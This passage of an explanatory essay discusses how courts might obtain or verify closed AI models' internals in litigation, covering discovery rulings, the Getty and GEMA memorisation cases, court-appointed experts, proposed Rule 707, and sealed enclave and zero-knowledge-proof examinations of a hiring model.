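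As of 5 December 2026, no court appears to have ordered an AI developer to hand over a closed model's weights or let an expert examine them, although a sealed or unreported order could exist. One order does mention weights, but it applies to the film studios suing the image generator Midjourney, not to Midjourney itself. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) describes this June 2026 ruling, which requires the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" how they have developed or trained AI tools that make consumer images or video of the disputed works, including datasets, data sources "or model weights". A document that describes the weights might well satisfy the order.

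Courts have ordered much more disclosure of models' output. In January 2026 a New York judge upheld orders to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered another 88 million in March. The newspapers were also allowed to inspect ChatGPT's source code in an offline room, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

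### How a judge might treat a request for weights

The best guide to a judge's likely attitude is an antitrust case in which X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. They asked for OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated their own chatbot, Grok. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the request in *X Corp. v. Apple Inc* (2026). He found the code irrelevant and added that, even if it were relevant, a party that wants such sensitive material must first try to get the information some other way.

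The rejected warehouse applicant could meet that condition more easily than xAI did. Her expert could first have the vendor edit her CV and rerun the prompt, and ask for the model's internals only if the results didn't show whether she was rejected for missing experience or for illness.

OpenAI had also offered xAI a bargain in which it would either agree that neither side could rely on source code or give up any argument that the code made integration infeasible. The hiring tool's vendor could similarly avoid an examination by agreeing not to argue that missing experience explained the score. This would help the applicant win her case, but she still wouldn't learn why the model gave her that score.

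Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for such disputes. The judge first asks whether the claimant lacks the means to prove the claim now and could prove it with the developer's access. The second step compares two ratios:

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

The baseline is the least access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. For a hiring case, Cen and colleagues suggest allowing queries to the tool and providing information about how the employer uses it, and possibly a sample of applications. In their worked example, a publisher sues a developer over copied articles and requests the full weights. Cen and colleagues think this request would probably fail the second step. At the third step, the developer can offer a safer alternative that serves the claimant equally well.

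That prediction fits poorly with how they measure benefit, as the amount the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. Suppose querying a tool is worth $50,000 on this measure and exposes the developer to $10,000 of risk, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 5. Access to the weights is worth $100 million, the cost of training an equivalent model. A leak would cost the developer $1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, so the risk is $10 million. The ratio is 10, and the request for the weights passes. A judge would do better to ask how far the access would advance the claim. The third step is more useful, because it would let the developer run the expert's experiments on its own machines instead of handing over a copy.

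### Two rulings on what a model's weights contain

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights contained copyrighted works. Neither ruling depended on an expert's search through the weights.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, the main copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain. Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability* reports evidence from Stability's expert that one training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte file containing the weights.

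That ratio means the model can't store everything it saw, but it could still store some of it. At two kilobytes each, 3.44 gigabytes would hold the lyrics of about 1.7 million songs. The judge didn't have to consider this possibility because, according to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty never argued that the model stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights had involved copying. Wiggin (2025) quotes Mrs Justice Smith's answer that a model which never contains or stores the copies is not an infringing copy, even though exposure to them changed its weights. According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), the judge found as a fact that the weights never contained any infringing copies.

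A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had used simple prompts to get the lyrics of well-known songs from ChatGPT. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that both sides agreed the lyrics were in the training data, and that the court thought the texts too long and complex to match by coincidence. The court also relied on research showing that models can memorise training data. OpenAI argued that GEMA should have to point to specific data in the model, but the court disagreed. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court treated memorisation inside the model as copying, separate from any copying in the output.

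The court's reasoning about coincidence is strong. A model that had never seen a song but could still guess each next word correctly half the time would get 50 words in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts. A black-box test can therefore prove that a model has memorised a text without showing where the weights store it. Proving that a model hasn't memorised a text is harder, since a different prompt might produce lyrics that a hundred earlier prompts didn't.

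The two rulings can both be right, because they concern different models and the claimants made different arguments. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* and *GEMA v. OpenAI* list both rulings as under appeal. GEMA's method won't help much with a hiring decision, because an inference that an applicant has been ill may leave nothing in the output except a lower score, whereas a song comes out of the model word for word.

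### Experts who work for the court

American federal courts can already order a test of something one side controls. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, data and objects, and Rule 45 extends this by subpoena to people and companies outside the suit. If the warehouse applicant sued only the employer and the vendor, the developer would be an outsider, and Cen and colleagues note that courts protect outsiders more strongly against demands for access.

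The judge could leave the testing to each side's own experts, as New Jersey did with the Alcotest, or appoint a neutral one. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to appoint an expert at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The judge may ask the parties for names, and the expert must consent. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert before trial and cross-examine them at trial. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge sets. The parties can still call their own experts. Judges seldom use this power, but it suits a closed model well because a protective order could give only the expert access to the weights while both sides learn the findings.

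A special master does more of a judge's work. Under Rule 53 of the federal civil rules, a master can manage disputes before trial and, in some circumstances, hear evidence and recommend findings, much as King did in *Chun* under New Jersey's procedure. A master with technical training could decide within hours whether the expert may install a program or take a result off the premises, while a judge might need weeks and two rounds of written argument.

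Civil courts in Germany, Austria and France appoint experts much more routinely, as the Vienna court did in CK's case. German patent courts have also developed a way to protect secrets when a neutral expert inspects a machine or program that may infringe a patent. The patent owner's lawyers can attend if they promise to keep what they learn from their own client, and the court later decides how much of the expert's report the client may read. With a closed model, the applicant's lawyer could attend the inspection, and the developer could object to particular passages of the report before the applicant saw them. This would also fit the EU court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet*, under which alleged trade secrets go first to a court or regulator.

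There are few detailed proposals for using these powers to examine a model's internals. Cen and colleagues come fairly close when they suggest supervised testing and sandboxes as substitutes for handing material over. They also list expertise, computing power and infrastructure among the things claimants lack. A court-appointed expert would supply only the expertise, so the court would also have to order someone to provide the computing power and infrastructure.

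#### Cost, scarce expertise and the developer's staff

If two specialists charged $400 an hour and needed four weeks to prepare, run and write up the experiments, their fees would come to $128,000, probably more than one rejected shift supervisor's claim is worth. A collective action like *Mobley* could spread the cost over many applicants, but only if they shared a question about how the model works. Black-box tests are much cheaper, so a judge should normally insist on them first.

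Suitable experts may also be hard to find. Few people outside the developers have worked on the internals of a large closed model, and someone from a rival developer would be an obvious security risk. Academics can face the same objection. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, artists suing AI companies wanted to use Dr Zhao as an expert. He had released tools meant to disrupt the defendants' products, so the court treated him as a competitor and barred him from their highly confidential material. The judge in *Flores*, however, had let Rudin see the COMPAS models despite her open hostility to the company. It is hard to predict one ruling from the other, although Zhao's tools, unlike Rudin's criticism, were aimed at the products themselves.

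Even a neutral expert would need the developer's engineers to help find the right version of the model, load it and reproduce any hidden instructions or filters around it. Those engineers work for a company with an interest in the result, but excluding them would be a mistake because they know things an outsider could miss. In *Chun*, the company's own programmer revealed the fuel-cell adjustment that both sides' reviewers had overlooked. The court could instead require the engineers to answer the expert's questions in writing, under oath and with a copy to each side.

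The developer could also learn a claimant's strategy from the experiments the claimant's private expert requests. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a term that would have made the plaintiffs ask Meta for extra paper copies of its code, partly because this could involve Meta in the plaintiffs' work with their experts. A neutral expert avoids most of this problem, since both sides hear the findings anyway.

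### Rule 707 and evidence produced by AI

The findings from examining a model must also be admissible. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Proposed Rule 707 would extend those requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works.

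According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the first draft of the rule covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. Most commenters thought that term too broad. Some wanted the rule always to require an expert, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. Perlin and his critics had much the same argument about TrueAllele. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to recommend the rule yet. Its redraft covers only artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to "explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

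Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a higher committee sent proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 back for more study in June. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) says a small conference with technical experts and lawyers is set for 15 October. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

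The rule wouldn't give anyone access to a model. It probably wouldn't apply to the warehouse applicant's score either, if she were challenging the score itself and nobody offered it as an expert opinion. But if the developer offered a natural-language autoencoder's description of the hiring model's activations as evidence that the model never considered illness, the redraft would normally require an expert to explain why anyone should believe the description.

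### A sealed examination, step by step

If a developer refuses to let even a court's expert see its weights, it could run the examination in a secure enclave. This is a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter while a program runs there. Some AI chips, including the H100, have a mode that works this way. For the warehouse applicant, the procedure could go as follows.

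1. **Commit.** When the developer deploys a version of the model, it puts the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The developer deposits the fingerprint with a third party, which records the date.
2. **Log.** The vendor keeps the applicant's exact prompt, the sampling settings, the model version and the score of 54.
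3. **Agree.** After she sues, the court's expert and both sides settle which activations stand for "missing experience" and "illness", which interventions to make and how many times to run each. They put all this in a program that everyone can read, and record the program's fingerprint too.
4. **Load.** The enclave starts the program, and the chip signs a statement that identifies it. The expert checks the statement, and the developer sends in the encrypted weights. The program computes their fingerprint and stops if it differs from the deposited one.
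5. **Replay.** The program runs the original prompt 200 times to see whether 54 is a normal score for it. It does the same for the CV without the gap.
6. **Intervene.** It runs the five patching experiments described earlier, which add or remove "missing experience" and "illness", 200 times each.
7. **Release.** The program outputs seven average scores, which the enclave signs, and then erases everything else.

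The first step needs a precaution for very small models. If each of network A's six weights is a multiple of 0.5 between −2 and 2, there are only 531,441 possible networks. A laptop could hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches the fingerprint. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and revealing that number only to the enclave. A credit agency with a short formula would need this precaution, but a language model has far too many weights to guess.

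### Where the procedure can fail

**The replay may give a different result.** Random sampling can change the score from one run to the next, and even with the randomness switched off, results can vary because computers round their sums. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are processing together. The resulting small difference can change which of two nearly equally likely words the model picks, and every later word may then change as well.

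Averaging deals with most of this. Suppose individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 200 runs for each of two conditions, chance would typically move the difference between their averages by about 0.4 points, so a real difference of 9 points would be obvious. But the averages describe how the model tends to treat the applicant's CV, and she got only one run. If the scores follow a bell curve, a CV that averages 54 reaches the cut-off of 60 about 7% of the time, and one that averages 63 reaches it about 77% of the time. The gap therefore cut her chance of passing from about 77% to about 7%, but she might still have failed without it.

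**The deposited model may not be the one the developer served.** The fingerprint shows that the enclave loaded the weights the developer deposited, but not that those weights scored the applicant. The two models could differ without any intent to deceive, since companies often serve a compressed version of a model to save money.

Replaying a thousand logged applications would expose a substitute model that usually gives different scores, but not one that differs only for unusual people. Networks A and B give the same scores to everyone with at least as many years in the job as missed payments, so if the logs contained only such people, a lender that had used B could deposit A and pass the replay. Serving the model from an enclave is more reliable, because each score then comes with a signature linking it to the deposited weights. The developer would have to set this up before any dispute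 arose.

**Results can leak secrets.** A hostile expert could write a program that hides pieces of the weights in its output, which is one reason for both sides to read the program first. Limiting the output helps more. Seven whole-number scores from 0 to 100 can carry at most 47 bits, about as much as six letters of text. Leakage would become a serious concern if the program released activations, or if hundreds of claimants each ran experiments and pooled the results.

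**The enclave may not be secure.** Everyone has to trust the chip's maker, whose keys sign the enclave's statements. Researchers have also extracted secrets from enclaves by physically tampering with the machine, and here the developer normally owns the machine. Hardware at a neutral site would be safer, but the developer would then have more reason to worry that its weights could leak.

Before the third step, the expert would have to find out which activations stand for illness, because nobody knows that in advance. This means training probes, trying them on other CVs and discarding the ones that respond to something else, which takes days or weeks of work on the model. The enclave can host this work too, but the expert would need many more outputs than seven numbers. The sealed run is therefore better for checking an explanation than for finding one, and a developer that had already offered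 an explanation would have little excuse for refusing the run.

The procedure also depends on how long developers must keep old model versions, since a fingerprint can't bring back a deleted file.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a calculation on secret numbers was correct without revealing the numbers. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to explanations of confidential models. Its example is a bank that refuses someone a loan and has a motive to give an explanation that hides discrimination.

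The bank first commits to its weights, much as in the enclave procedure. For each applicant it then produces a decision, an explanation and a proof that both came from the committed weights. An applicant who gets the proof with the decision knows that the bank used the same model for the decision and the explanation.

The explanations come from LIME, an established black-box method that approximates a complicated model with a simple weighted sum near one input. LIME makes up *n* inputs *z*ᵢ close to the applicant's, records the model's answer *f*(*z*ᵢ) to each, and finds the coefficients *w* that minimise

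Σ πᵢ (*f*(*z*ᵢ) − *w* · *z*ᵢ)² + ‖*w*‖₁

Here πᵢ gives more weight to inputs closer to the applicant's, and the last term pushes unimportant coefficients towards zero. The largest coefficients are the explanation. A bank could cheat by picking neighbours that produce the explanation it wants, so Yadav and colleagues generate them from two random numbers, one from the bank and one from the applicant, and neither side can control the result alone. A court could choose the random seeds for an enclave in the same way.

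They tested the system on neural networks with two layers of 16 hidden units and 14 to 23 inputs, and used 300 neighbours for each explanation.

| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make a proof | Up to about 1.5 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | Up to about 0.12 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | Up to about 13 kilobytes | 18.3 kilobytes |

BorderLIME looks for the nearest input that gets the opposite decision, then explains the model's behaviour around that input. It is meant for applicants so far from the cut-off that all similar applicants get the same decision, which makes an ordinary LIME explanation uninformative.

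These networks have at most about 650 weights, so a model with 500 billion is more than 700 million times larger. Proofs of a single run, without an explanation, have been made for much larger models. A 2024 system called zkLLM could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, the 300 runs for a LIME explanation would take about three days, and the 1,400 runs in the sealed examination about two weeks. If the time grows in proportion to model size, the 1,400 runs would take one machine about a year and a half for a 500-billion-parameter model. Several machines could share the work, and proof systems keep improving, but for now an enclave is the more realistic choice for a frontier model.

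Neither technology can verify that the method explains the decision. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a bank from training a model to discriminate while producing innocent-looking LIME explanations. The proof would still be valid, because the bank would have run LIME on the committed weights.

A mechanistic result can mislead in a similar way even when its signature is genuine. In the earlier patching example, removing "illness" left the score at 54, although illness alone was enough to lower it. The court's program should therefore include all five interventions, and the enclave should sign a list of every run, so that nobody can keep redefining "illness" until they get the answer they want. The expert should be cross-examined on whether the chosen activations represent illness at all.
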